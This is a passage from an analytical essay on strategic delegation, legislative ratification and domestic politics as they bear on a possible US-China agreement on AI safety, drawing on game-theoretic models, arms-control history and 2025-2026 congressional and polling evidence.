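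The model also assumes that the talks always succeed. If they fail with delegates at 4/7, each state makes an effort of only 4/7 and gets 0.98. If the talks fail more than about one time in five, both governments would do better on average by never negotiating.

### Who decides after a breakdown

Much of the damage in this model comes from the assumption that the delegate controls his state's policy after the talks fail. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, modeled bargaining with and without this assumption. Two nations bargain over a shared good, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions, that competes for resources with a private good, such as health care. Each principal picks an agent from a population with varied tastes. If the talks fail, agents under weak delegation report back to their principals, who decide what to do, while agents under strong delegation decide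 themselves.

Both arrangements lead the principals to send agents unlike themselves. Segendorff works out a numerical example for two identical principals, measuring each person's taste for the private good on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Agent's taste for the private good | Share of resources spent on the shared good | Each principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 0.80 | 1.278 |
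| Principals negotiate in person | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Strong delegation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

Weak delegation loses about a fifth of the gain from negotiating, and strong delegation leaves both principals worse off than if they had never negotiated. In Segendorff's model, nations can't pay each other, so a tough agent benefits his own side by getting it to do less and the other side to do more. When both sides try this, less of the shared good is produced.

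The worked model behaves similarly. If the governments take back control after talks fail, each makes an effort of 1, whoever did the negotiating. Each government now sends a delegate with a weight of 0.75 and gets 1.875, so they lose a quarter of the gain instead of three quarters.

Governments may nevertheless let their delegates control the fallback decision. In a second essay, Segendorff lets the principals choose how much power to hand over as well as whom to send, and they hand over all of it. A has the same incentive in the worked model. Against an honest delegate from B, it can get at most 2.17 with weak delegation, compared with 2.45 if its delegate also controls the fallback.

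Strong delegation is easier to find between voters and presidents than between presidents and envoys. A president can phone an envoy whose actions he dislikes, while voters unhappy with their president may have to wait years for an election or protest. Segendorff uses the burden of mass demonstrations as his example of what stops a principal from intervening.

### Voters, majorities and secret orders

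Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, modeled how people vote when they expect the government they elect to negotiate an environmental agreement. A voter has reason to support candidates who are less green than she is. When pollution is fully global, the elected politicians pay no attention to the environment and their agreement achieves nothing. If governments can't negotiate, and voters know it, the elected politicians can be greener, the damage smaller and the typical voter better off.

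This result is discouraging because a catastrophe caused by AI would also cross borders. But it holds only if voters choose a government partly for how it will bargain over one subject, and few seem to follow such subjects closely enough. In December 2010, just before the Senate voted on a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, a Pew survey found that 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

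The result also depends on the set-up. In *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?*, two unequal countries negotiate without side payments. Voters in one country elect a government greener than the median voter, and voters in the other elect a less green one, but the agreement still cuts pollution more than no cooperation would. Spycher studies coalitions that countries can choose whether to join. If the delegates decide both membership and emissions, the principals can reach the best outcome available to them.

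Voting rules can reverse the incentive to send a tougher delegate. An agreement between two states needs both signatures, but many bodies decide by majority. *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad, 2008) models districts whose delegates vote on a public project and on who pays for it. A delegate who is lukewarm about the project pays less if he belongs to the winning coalition, but he is less likely to belong. This is because the coalition forms among those who value the project most and need the least compensation, and it taxes everyone else.

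When a bare majority is enough, a district left out of the majority loses a lot, so districts send enthusiasts. They send sceptics when the rule demands near-unanimity, because the majority then has hardly anyone left to tax. Harstad notes that this fits the European Union. The Council, which usually needs unanimity or a large majority, has a reputation for resisting change, while the Commission and the Parliament decide by simple majority and seem more in favour of change. The pattern could have other causes, and he presents it as consistent with the theory rather than as a test of it.

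All of this assumes the other side knows what kind of delegate it faces. In the worked model, B pays because it expects A's delegate to do little after a breakdown. If A secretly orders an ordinary diplomat to be tough, B can't see the orders, and A could claim to have given them even if it hadn't.

In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether a contract can commit an agent if the other players can't observe it. He found that it can't if everyone knows that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing an agent. Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. Terms that the principal writes only to motivate the agent or to share risk may then also commit the agent. For example, a negotiator might be tough because his promotion depends on a security ministry, even without any secret order.

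The other side can more easily tell what a delegate wants if the delegate has a long public record. Even then, the appointment commits a government only as long as it doesn't interfere with the delegate. At the Kyoto climate talks, for example, the American position changed within days of Al Gore's arrival.

### Experiments with delegates

Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, in *Bargaining through Agents* (2000), had people bargain in the laboratory either face to face or through agents. Bargaining through agents was less efficient, as one would expect from the theory, though agents can also spoil a deal through misunderstanding.

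Fershtman and Gneezy, in *Strategic Delegation* (2001), used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders received less when the proposer acted through a delegate. A likely reason is that rejecting an insulting offer also hurts the delegate, who may not deserve it. If so, the proposer benefited mainly from responders' reluctance to hurt the delegate, rather than from the delegate's toughness.

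The experiment closest to an AI agreement is in Milinski and colleagues' *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016). Participants paid into a common pool and risked losing their money if the total fell short of a target. In some groups, members elected a representative to decide for them and could re-elect or replace that person after each game. The groups preferred selfish representatives, who consistently held back contributions, while fairer players made up almost the whole shortfall. Everyone gained, but the selfish representatives and their groups gained most.

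This resembles the row of the worked model in which A sends a tough delegate and B an honest one. It depends on someone being willing to cover the gap. In a two-party negotiation only the other party can do that, and B's best reply in the model is to send a tough delegate too.

### Why a hawk may win approval more cheaply

A tough reputation can also make an agreement easier to pass at home. The usual example is Richard Nixon, whose long record of anti-communism protected him when he opened relations with China. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* that doves can get arms control treaties ratified too, but have to give more in return.

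They argue that few senators can judge whether the other country will keep a treaty, and that the president knows more than senators do. A dovish president would like to cut weapons anyway, so he might sign even if he expected the other side to cheat. Senators therefore learn little from his signature. A hawkish president would not sign a treaty he expected the other side to break, so his signature alone reassures them.

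A dovish president can reassure the Senate by finding a well-informed, hawkish senator to vouch for the treaty. In return, that senator can demand concessions, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. These extra concessions are the ratification premium. The endorsement can still convince other senators because they can see what the president conceded, and the hawk would have demanded more to vouch for an unsafe treaty.

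Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. The Senate approved Nixon's 1972 nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union by 88 votes to 2. Nixon promised the military a new submarine and a new bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do [them] anyway". The leading Senate hawk, Henry Jackson, settled for an amendment demanding equal limits in the next treaty.

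Jimmy Carter signed the next treaty, SALT II, in 1979. He had already cancelled the B-1 bomber and spoken of eliminating all nuclear weapons. Carter had asked for military spending to rise by 3 percent a year in real terms, but Senator Sam Nunn, whose judgement on defence other senators followed, wanted at least 4 to 5 percent. In December Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the treaty. The political scientist Dan Caldwell thinks it would have passed if the Senate had voted in August.

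In the second pair, George W. Bush's treaty with Russia met almost no resistance, although it relied on an earlier treaty for inspections. Barack Obama's New START was similar in its main terms and added new inspections. When Obama sent the treaty to the Senate, he promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons, later raised to about $85 billion over ten years. Senator Jon Kyl, whom the White House had courted in at least thirty exchanges, withdrew his support anyway. Obama found other endorsers, and the treaty passed by 71 votes to 26.

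Two pairs of treaties can't rule out other explanations. Russia invaded Georgia between Bush's treaty and Obama's, and Republicans and Democrats grew further apart. Kreps and colleagues admit that a senator who distrusts the treaty behaves the same way as one who wants to deny the president a victory. Ratification rates also do not differ significantly between Democratic and Republican presidents. The cases do document the bargaining over price well, with amounts and dates.

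Being a hawk also helps a president only up to a point. If the president will accept only cuts smaller than the other country's minimum, the two countries cannot reach an agreement to ratify.

The argument concerns presidents, and a hawkish envoy may not bring the same benefit. To placate Senator Jackson, Carter let one of the senator's protégés, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, represent the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the SALT II delegation. Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing summit, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. A hawk on the delegation helps at home only if he defends the treaty, and if he denounces it instead, having served on the delegation gives his criticism authority.

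The worked model gives a rough idea of how large the domestic benefit has to be. Suppose a text negotiated by tough delegates on both sides is certain to pass and is worth 1.63 to each state. A text negotiated by honest delegates is worth 2 to each state if it passes, but it might fail, which would leave each state with 1.5. The two governments would then prefer tough delegates only if the honest delegates' text had less than about a 27 percent chance of passing in both countries.

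Kreps and colleagues treat the other country's concession as fixed, so they set aside the possibility that a hawkish Senate wins better terms abroad. They explain why better terms might not satisfy such a Senate. A senator who gets a concession from the foreign government during the talks can still ask the president for another before the vote.

### The American refusals at Paris and the UN

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. About 60 countries signed it, including China. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

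Both delegates were stating the president's policy in these speeches. Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, three weeks before Paris, and Kratsios helped draft the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. On Segendorff's logic, the speeches could be a way to lower what other countries expected the United States to do, so that they would offer more, but only if the president wanted an agreement more than his delegates did. A delegate who shares the leader's view may be an obstacle to agreement, but sending him isn't strategic delegation.

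Nor did either of them plead a constraint at home. They presented the refusal as what the United States wanted.

Harstad's argument about majorities suggests why the United States lost little by refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Staying out of a winning coalition hurts when the coalition can make outsiders pay. The countries that signed could not tax the United States or bind its companies, so it had little reason to send a delegate who was eager for an agreement.

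The ratification premium doesn't depend on any difference between delegate and leader, so it fits the American case better. An administration that had refused two international texts on AI could more easily persuade sceptical senators that a third was safe. Those refusals could lend credibility to Trump's announcement of joint guardrails with China in November 2026. There is no sign that anyone planned this effect in Paris, but it doesn't depend on planning.

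Kreps and colleagues point out that few interest groups take part in debates on nuclear treaties, whereas in trade many organised interests lobby and inform Congress, which raises the number of people a president has to make concessions to. AI looks more like trade than arms control in this respect.

### Bessent, Clayton and the officials China has sent

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the China dialogue, probably because he was already leading related talks. Asia Society notes that the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that the president had put him in charge of, and that he has a long-standing interest in AI. He has also taken a harder line on chip sales than the commerce secretary, which might make him look like a deliberate choice. The Treasury is not traditionally a major player on AI, and his small staff has to coordinate with every agency that wants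 to take part.

His critics worry that he will be too soft. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, objects that the Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". It fears that finance ministries will produce binding commitments because these look like achievements at a summit. If senators share this fear, Bessent has the dove's problem, whatever his views on chips. He would need someone with more technical or military standing to vouch for an agreement. The National Security Agency could do so, and it would probably ask for something in return. (Kreps and colleagues do not discuss AI, so this is an extension of their argument.)

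In October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton's post is weak evidence of his preferences, and weaker evidence of how they compare with the president's, even if an intelligence chief might be expected to distrust China more than a treasury secretary does. Bessent, rather than Clayton, explained the dialogue in public in November and described what the two presidents had agreed about military AI. Clayton's appointment is therefore weak evidence of who is bargaining with Beijing. It would matter more if Trump gave him control over what the United States does if the talks fail, because that power makes a tough delegate effective in Segendorff's model.

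In April 2026, the White House forced out the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing advanced models, four days after he started. Asia Society attributes this to his earlier work at Anthropic, an AI company then in dispute with the administration. Strategic delegation requires a leader to appoint people who disagree with him in a useful direction. Because the White House removed someone it suspected of disagreeing, foreign counterparts have some reason to expect that its remaining delegates think as the president does.

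China sent diplomats from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania to the first government dialogue on AI with the United States, in Geneva in May 2024, although the ministry also has an arms control department. The R Street Institute complains that sending diplomats instead of engineers and scientists limited what the talks could cover. A vice minister of science and technology has represented China at some international meetings on AI safety, including the one in Paris in 2025.

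Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these officials was tougher than Xi Jinping, which also makes it less likely that Beijing chose them for their toughness. A tough delegate wins concessions only if the other side can see that he is tougher than his leader, and Chinese officials seldom reveal such differences. Beijing could gain more by sending a delegate with no power to decide, and one from its foreign ministry would come close to that. According to Asia Society, the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the agencies that run China's AI policy, including the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the armed forces.

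### Bureaucratic explanations

Asia Society calls the general problem an expertise–authority gap. In both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models have little power, and more powerful officials lack that skill. The American testing centre relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and can't stop a release. The National Cyber Director's office has sought the leading role, but it specialises in network defence. The State Department has a bureau for arms control and strategic stability, which would be well suited to handle part of the dialogue. China has a similar spread of agencies, and its nearest equivalent to the American testing centre is a network of institutes that doesn't test models collectively.

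On this account, governments choose negotiators based on who ran the last negotiation, who has influence with the leader and which agency won an argument. The delegate's own opinion of AI safety hardly matters. This explanation fits Bessent well, and also the Geneva delegation, which treated AI as one more item in relations with the United States.

The choice of negotiators explains less about why talks stop. Asia Society argues that the Geneva channel failed to survive the change of American president mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff had run it. But the new president had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy and began to dismantle it at once, so a better-staffed channel might also have ended. Asia Society accepts that mistrust and strategic competition remain fundamental.

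Strategic delegation would leave different evidence. A president who had publicly asked for mandatory tests before release might appoint a well-known opponent of such tests, pass over officials already responsible for the subject, and make the appointment awkward to reverse. None of the American appointments described here fits that pattern, and too little is known about the Chinese ones to tell whether they do.

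The two explanations call for different replies from the other side. When a delegate can concede but would rather not, it makes sense to appeal to the leader, who wants the agreement more than the delegate does. When a delegate has no authority over the agencies concerned, the leader may be just as willing to accept the text but has yet to make anyone carry it out. To tell which explanation applies, a counterpart could ask a Chinese diplomat which body would receive an incident report, or ask Bessent which agency would send one. A tough delegate with authority could answer and still refuse to concede, while one without it would have to check with his government first.

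The makeup of later delegations may also indicate what each government wants to discuss. The US Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, so their presence would suggest that Washington wanted to discuss weapons of mass destruction in technical detail. On the Chinese side, Asia Society is watching for Zeng Yi, a scientist who heads a state-backed AI safety institute in Beijing. He has no formal negotiating authority, so his presence would be better evidence of what Beijing is ready to discuss than of what it is ready to sign.

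## Claims that a legislature will not agree

A negotiator who says that Congress will not pass an agreement is claiming both that the agreement has to go to Congress and that it would fail there. The other side can check the first claim against law and past practice without guessing anyone's motives. Reports of the 2026 talks with China don't describe an American official making either claim about AI, but much of the evidence for judging both is already public.

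### How the United States makes agreements

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. A president can instead submit an agreement to both houses as an ordinary bill. It then needs a majority in each, although opponents in the Senate can usually raise the requirement there to 60 votes by refusing to end debate (a filibuster). The choice of route can decide the result. In 1993 the Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38, which was enough for a bill but too few for a treaty. A president can also make an executive agreement under his own constitutional powers or under authority Congress has already given him by law.

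The Congressional Research Service counted 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, including executive agreements that Congress authorised or approved. A study of the years 1946 to 1972 found that 88.3 percent of all agreements rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2 percent were treaties, and 5.5 percent rested on the president's authority alone. Congress therefore makes the typical American agreement possible by passing a law, often years earlier, and does not vote on the agreement itself.

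These counts give a postal arrangement the same weight as a nuclear treaty, and the president has less freedom to make agreements on arms. A 1961 law forbids him to commit the country to significant limits on its forces or weapons without a treaty or new legislation. The law has not stopped presidents from agreeing on ways to avoid accidents. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea both took effect on the day they were signed.

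### Which AI commitments need Congress

| Commitment | Consent it needs in the United States | How strong is "Congress will not pass it"? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials compare methods of testing models | The president's | Weak |
| Each government warns the other of incidents it knows about | The president's | Weak |
| Companies must report incidents to their own government | Probably a new law | Moderate |
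| Models must pass tests before release | A new law | Strong |
| A binding limit on computing power used in training | A treaty or a bill, and a law that applies it to companies | Strong |
| Foreign inspectors enter private data centres | A treaty or a bill, and a law that lets them in | Strong |

Governments have made the least formal commitments without a legislature's approval. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human should make any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes their joint statement as brief and non-binding. The understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent described in November 2026 was even less formal. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

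The middle of the table is less clear, because presidents can stretch old laws. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, without asking Congress. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and that the company withdrew them from public release. An administration that can get a model withdrawn this way will have trouble persuading Beijing that it needs Congress to delay one.

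But Congress wrote the export laws to keep technology away from foreign rivals, and a company could go to court if a president used them to keep a promise to a rival. A commitment that rests on an executive order can also end under the next president, as Biden's reporting rule did. China would therefore have good reason to ask for legislation even where a president could act without it.

Inspections may require further legislation even after a treaty is ratified. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997. Congress did not pass the law that governs inspections of American chemical plants until October 1998. The law requires a warrant if an owner refuses entry, bars inspectors from sending samples to foreign laboratories, and lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.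 This history supports an American negotiator's claim that Congress would resist inspections of data centres, but it also suggests that Congress might agree to inspections and then weaken them.

### What Congress has done about AI

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from President Trump's tax bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Its main sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, also voted to remove it. Later that year, House Republicans considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill. Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium* reported that they gave up even though the White House was pressing for a single federal standard. Trump then pursued the same aim through an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

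The vote is evidence against any claim that senators won't tolerate rules for AI companies. It is much weaker evidence about an international agreement, because many of the 99 senators were defending the rights of states or laws that protect children. Senator Josh Hawley, who helped defeat the ban, told Fox News that a national standard could start by banning chatbots for minors. A senator could hold all these views and still oppose letting Chinese inspectors into the United States.

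Members of Congress proposed much more in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the main bills. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists.

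In September the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, was discussing another bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. An administration would need similar powers to carry out an agreement on testing.

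None of these bills had become law by the beginning of December. A counterpart needs to be careful about why, because a bill can fail for lack of time as well as lack of votes, and a negotiator can describe either as opposition. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. He used a shortcut that requires unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. The headline of Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) is accurate, but only one senator blocked the bill, and the rest of the Senate did not have to take a position. The House was about to leave for the election campaign, and Speaker Mike Johnson had said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

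After the November election, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, from January 2027, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. How much this helps an AI agreement depends on the route used to approve it.

| Route | Votes needed in the Senate | Republicans needed if all 56 Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
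| Bill protected from the filibuster | 51 | 0 |
| Ordinary bill | 60 | 4 |
| Treaty | 67 | 11 |
| Bill that the president vetoes | 67, and 290 in the House | 11, and up to 31 in the House |

The assumption that all 56 would agree is optimistic. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that Democrats disagree about licensing and liability, and says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. The bill could then lose the votes that made it promising.

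Members of Congress who want stricter rules for AI companies may also want to be stricter with China. In late 2026, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports to the defence bill. One proposal under discussion would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If Beijing asked for chips in return for accepting a limit on training, an American negotiator could say with some confidence that Congress would object. He could not say the same about testing. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen had called in September for urgent talks with China about guardrails and testing. A claim that "Congress" will not agree is therefore too broad, and the other side should ask which part of the text its members would refuse.

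### What voters say they want

Polls suggest that the public would not oppose limits. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two policies. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed the development of AI capabilities, and 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The question did not mention China, so respondents did not have to consider whether a rival would slow down too.

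In early 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked voters about something closer to an international agreement. It gave more than 3,600 registered voters short arguments for and against each proposal before asking for their view. About three quarters, including majorities of both parties, favoured an international agency that would set standards for large AI projects and inspect them. These answers are better evidence than unprompted ones because respondents had seen arguments on both sides, but a real campaign against a treaty would be longer and less balanced.

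Later figures are harder to interpret. National Law Review cites an October 2026 survey in which 66 percent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, but gives neither the pollster nor the question. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters worried about electricity prices could give that answer without having any view on superintelligence.

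Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of them were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Opposition to nearby data centres might even help win support for a cap on computing power, but none of the measures was about such a cap.

The polls weaken one version of the claim, in which a negotiator says that voters would punish any senator who supported a limit. They don't show how a senator would vote on a text, because few voters follow treaties closely and senators may ignore a large majority that isn't paying attention.

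### A president more reluctant than Congress

On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The same day he said existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign a bill creating new rules. In November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said the technology needed watching.

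Trump's record is mixed. He had earlier said that he favoured kill switches, and he announced joint guardrails with Xi that same November. But the public evidence points to him being more reluctant than Congress to accept binding rules for American companies. Senior senators from both parties were negotiating a law while he was suggesting that he would refuse it.

If an American negotiator told China in these conditions that Congress would never accept mandatory tests, the claim would look like a way to hide the president's own opposition. China would do better to ask what would change the president's mind than to offer concessions to senators. National Law Review suggests that a poor election result could lead the administration and congressional Republicans to reconsider their resistance.

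A president who signed an agreement would no longer be threatening to veto the law needed to carry it out. Because of his reputation for resisting regulation, he could also win the votes of 11 Republicans for a treaty more easily than a Democratic successor could. Some Democrats might vote against it to deny him a victory, but there has been no vote on an AI agreement that could be used to estimate how many.

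Congress could still be the more reluctant party on an agreement with China. Its members have voted and spoken mainly about rules for American companies, such as audits. Congress can write and repeal those rules itself, and they don't raise the questions of trust that a promise to China would.

### Who can say no in China

China's constitution gives the power to ratify treaties and important agreements to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The Communist Party controls the committee, so the committee does not block agreements independently of the party leadership. If a Chinese negotiator says that the legislature will refuse an agreement, that refusal would be a decision by the leadership the negotiator represents.

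China has nevertheless pointed to its legislature. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and in 2000 the government announced that it had submitted the treaty to the National People's Congress for ratification. Twenty-five years later, the congress had still not ratified it. The party leadership could presumably have obtained a vote at any time, so the delay is easier to explain as the leadership's choice, perhaps to wait for the United States to ratify first, than as legislative resistance.

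Real opposition in China is more likely to come from the people who would have to carry out an agreement or who could persuade Xi against it. The armed forces and security services would object to foreign inspection, and economic planners to a limit on growth. An official who can't openly defeat an agreement may still fail to carry it out.

These officials disagree about AI, but outsiders see only traces of the disagreement. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a body meant to represent China in international discussions of AI safety, a victory for Chinese policy advocates who had long warned about catastrophic risks. It also saw a tension between international safety work and the leadership's priority of economic development, and was unsure how much influence the association would have within China. A claim that economic planners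 would resist a cap is therefore plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how many officials would side with them.

Lawfare explains why the usual evidence is missing for China. In the United States, courts, companies, researchers, journalists and local communities all take part in AI policy and disagree in public. The Chinese state suppresses dissent, and the heads of its AI companies rarely give Beijing public advice on how to respond to AI. An American negotiator therefore can't look up what a Chinese ministry said three years ago or send a senator to talk to the ministry's allies in parliament.

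A U.S. negotiator can check China's claims against what it already requires of its companies. Since 2023, firms offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms if the service can influence public opinion. A claim that China could not make companies submit information about their models would therefore be weak. A claim that it could not share that information with Washington would be harder to judge, because published rules give little indication of who would object.

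### Would a treaty bind only America?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that the difference between the American and Chinese systems is a reason to refuse an agreement. They believe Beijing favours AI arms control because American courts and officials would enforce it in the United States, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody obeyed it in China. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control, and accuse China of taking the benefits of trade agreements without accepting their burdens.

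If this is right, many of the usual remedies fail. A senator who expects China to cheat has no reason to accept a milder limit, or compensation for his state, because the limit would still bind only one side. His opposition would be genuine, and only confidence in inspections could reduce it. Dodge and Hochberg think such confidence is almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and inspectors could not tell the two uses apart.

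Gan's model offers a partial answer. In its illustrative example, a 32 percent chance of detecting a secret project in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, because the other country would then resume its own development. But a country that did cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time, which would reassure few senators. The model also assumes that inspectors can find a secret project at all, which Dodge and Hochberg deny.

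Their alternative also depends on controlling hardware. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, and they call hardware the most visible part of the technology, though they admit that some chips get past current controls. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, they can probably count some of the chips in a declared data centre. Neither task has to be done perfectly, but it is hard to be optimistic about the first and dismiss the second completely.

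Their second reason also has a weakness. If both countries stopped under an agreement, the United States would keep its lead, and China would gain on it only by cheating or if the terms were unequal. The objection therefore depends partly on how well inspections could detect cheating.

Chinese officials may see the United States as the country that escapes its commitments. It never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and it has left the Paris climate agreement twice. American courts constrain a president once Congress has passed a law, but they do little to hold a president to an informal promise. The Chinese government's behaviour in November 2026 is also some evidence against a plan to bind the United States while conceding little. If it had been eager to hold the United States to its words, it might have published the understanding on military AI, which its account of the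 meeting left out.

The argument is weakest against a channel for reporting incidents. If China failed to report its incidents, the United States could stop reporting too, and would have given up some information but no capability.

### Authority before the talks

In the Kennedy Round, American negotiators promised to abolish the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to do so. The Trade Act of 1974 addressed this problem by involving Congress from the start. It authorised the president to negotiate towards stated goals, but required him to consult committees and give notice before signing. In return, Congress promised to vote on the finished agreement by a deadline, by simple majority and without amendments.

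Congress approved the next world trade agreement, from the Tokyo Round, in 1979, by 395 votes to 7 in the House and 90 to 4 in the Senate. The agreement abolished the American Selling Price. Under the new procedure, opponents of one concession could no longer remove it and keep the rest, though this was not the only difference from 1967.

Congress could do something similar for AI by authorising talks on incident reporting and testing, requiring regular briefings for a few members, and promising a vote within 90 days. Since a simple majority would be enough, the 56 Democratic senators could pass an agreement without Republican votes. Congress could go further and pass a law giving the commerce secretary the necessary powers in advance, so that an agreement within the law's limits took effect on signature. Most American agreements already rest on statutes, so this would not be a great departure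 from existing practice.

Congress can break a promise to hold a vote, because either house can change its own rules. In April 2008 the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the deadline for voting on a trade agreement with Colombia, which Congress did not approve until 2011. Congress has also let the president's trade authority lapse, from 1994 to 2002 and again in 2021. The remedy also depends on having a president who wants an agreement, since one who opposes binding rules has no reason to ask for the power to negotiate them.

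Advance authority also reduces a negotiator's bargaining power. In the 100-unit example, suppose A's legislature authorises its leader to accept a burden of up to 55. B then knows that 55 can pass, so A's leader can no longer claim that the limit is 50. Congress could reduce this problem by publishing its goals and discussing the limits in private. But B would then be less certain that the text would pass, and the reason to seek advance authority was to give B that certainty.

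### Agreements that start without a vote

Governments can also start with measures that need no legislation and add the rest later. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that researchers disagree about this approach. Those who propose strict limits on AI mostly want treaties. Others think treaties will take too long to negotiate and ratify, and recommend voluntary standards and declarations that could lead to binding agreements.

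A framework convention is an intermediate option. Governments first ratify a broad treaty with general obligations, then negotiate protocols that fill in the details. The treaty is easier to ratify because it requires little. A protocol may still need its own vote, as Kyoto did even though the Senate had already approved the climate convention it was negotiated under.

Two leaders can also act in parallel. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Neither leader waited for a legislature. They also did not accept inspections, so each side had limited means of checking what the other had done. An American president could announce that government laboratories would follow a certain testing standard and invite China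 to do the same, but the president would soon need Congress to bind private companies.

### What ratification delay costs

Some arms control agreements have entered into force immediately, while others have taken several years. Gan models the computing power available for AI as doubling every six months, which gives a rough idea of how much could change before an agreement enters into force.

| Agreement | Time from signature to entry into force | Growth in computing power over the same time |
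|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | None | None |
| Treaty limiting missile defences, 1972 | 4 months | 1.6 times |
| New START, 2010 | 10 months | 3 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 51 months | About 360 times |

The risk of waiting depends on what the parties do in the meantime. In the first case, both keep developing AI until ratification. In Gan's baseline, a country at full speed takes 18 months to get from systems that automate AI engineering to systems better than top human experts in every field. The chance of catastrophe over that period is 75 percent, and three quarters of the accumulated danger falls in the last three months. By the same formula, the chance of catastrophe during ratification would be 29 percent if ratification took up the first 15 months and 65 percent if it took up only the last three. If the total risk were 25 percent, these figures would be about 7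 and 19 percent.

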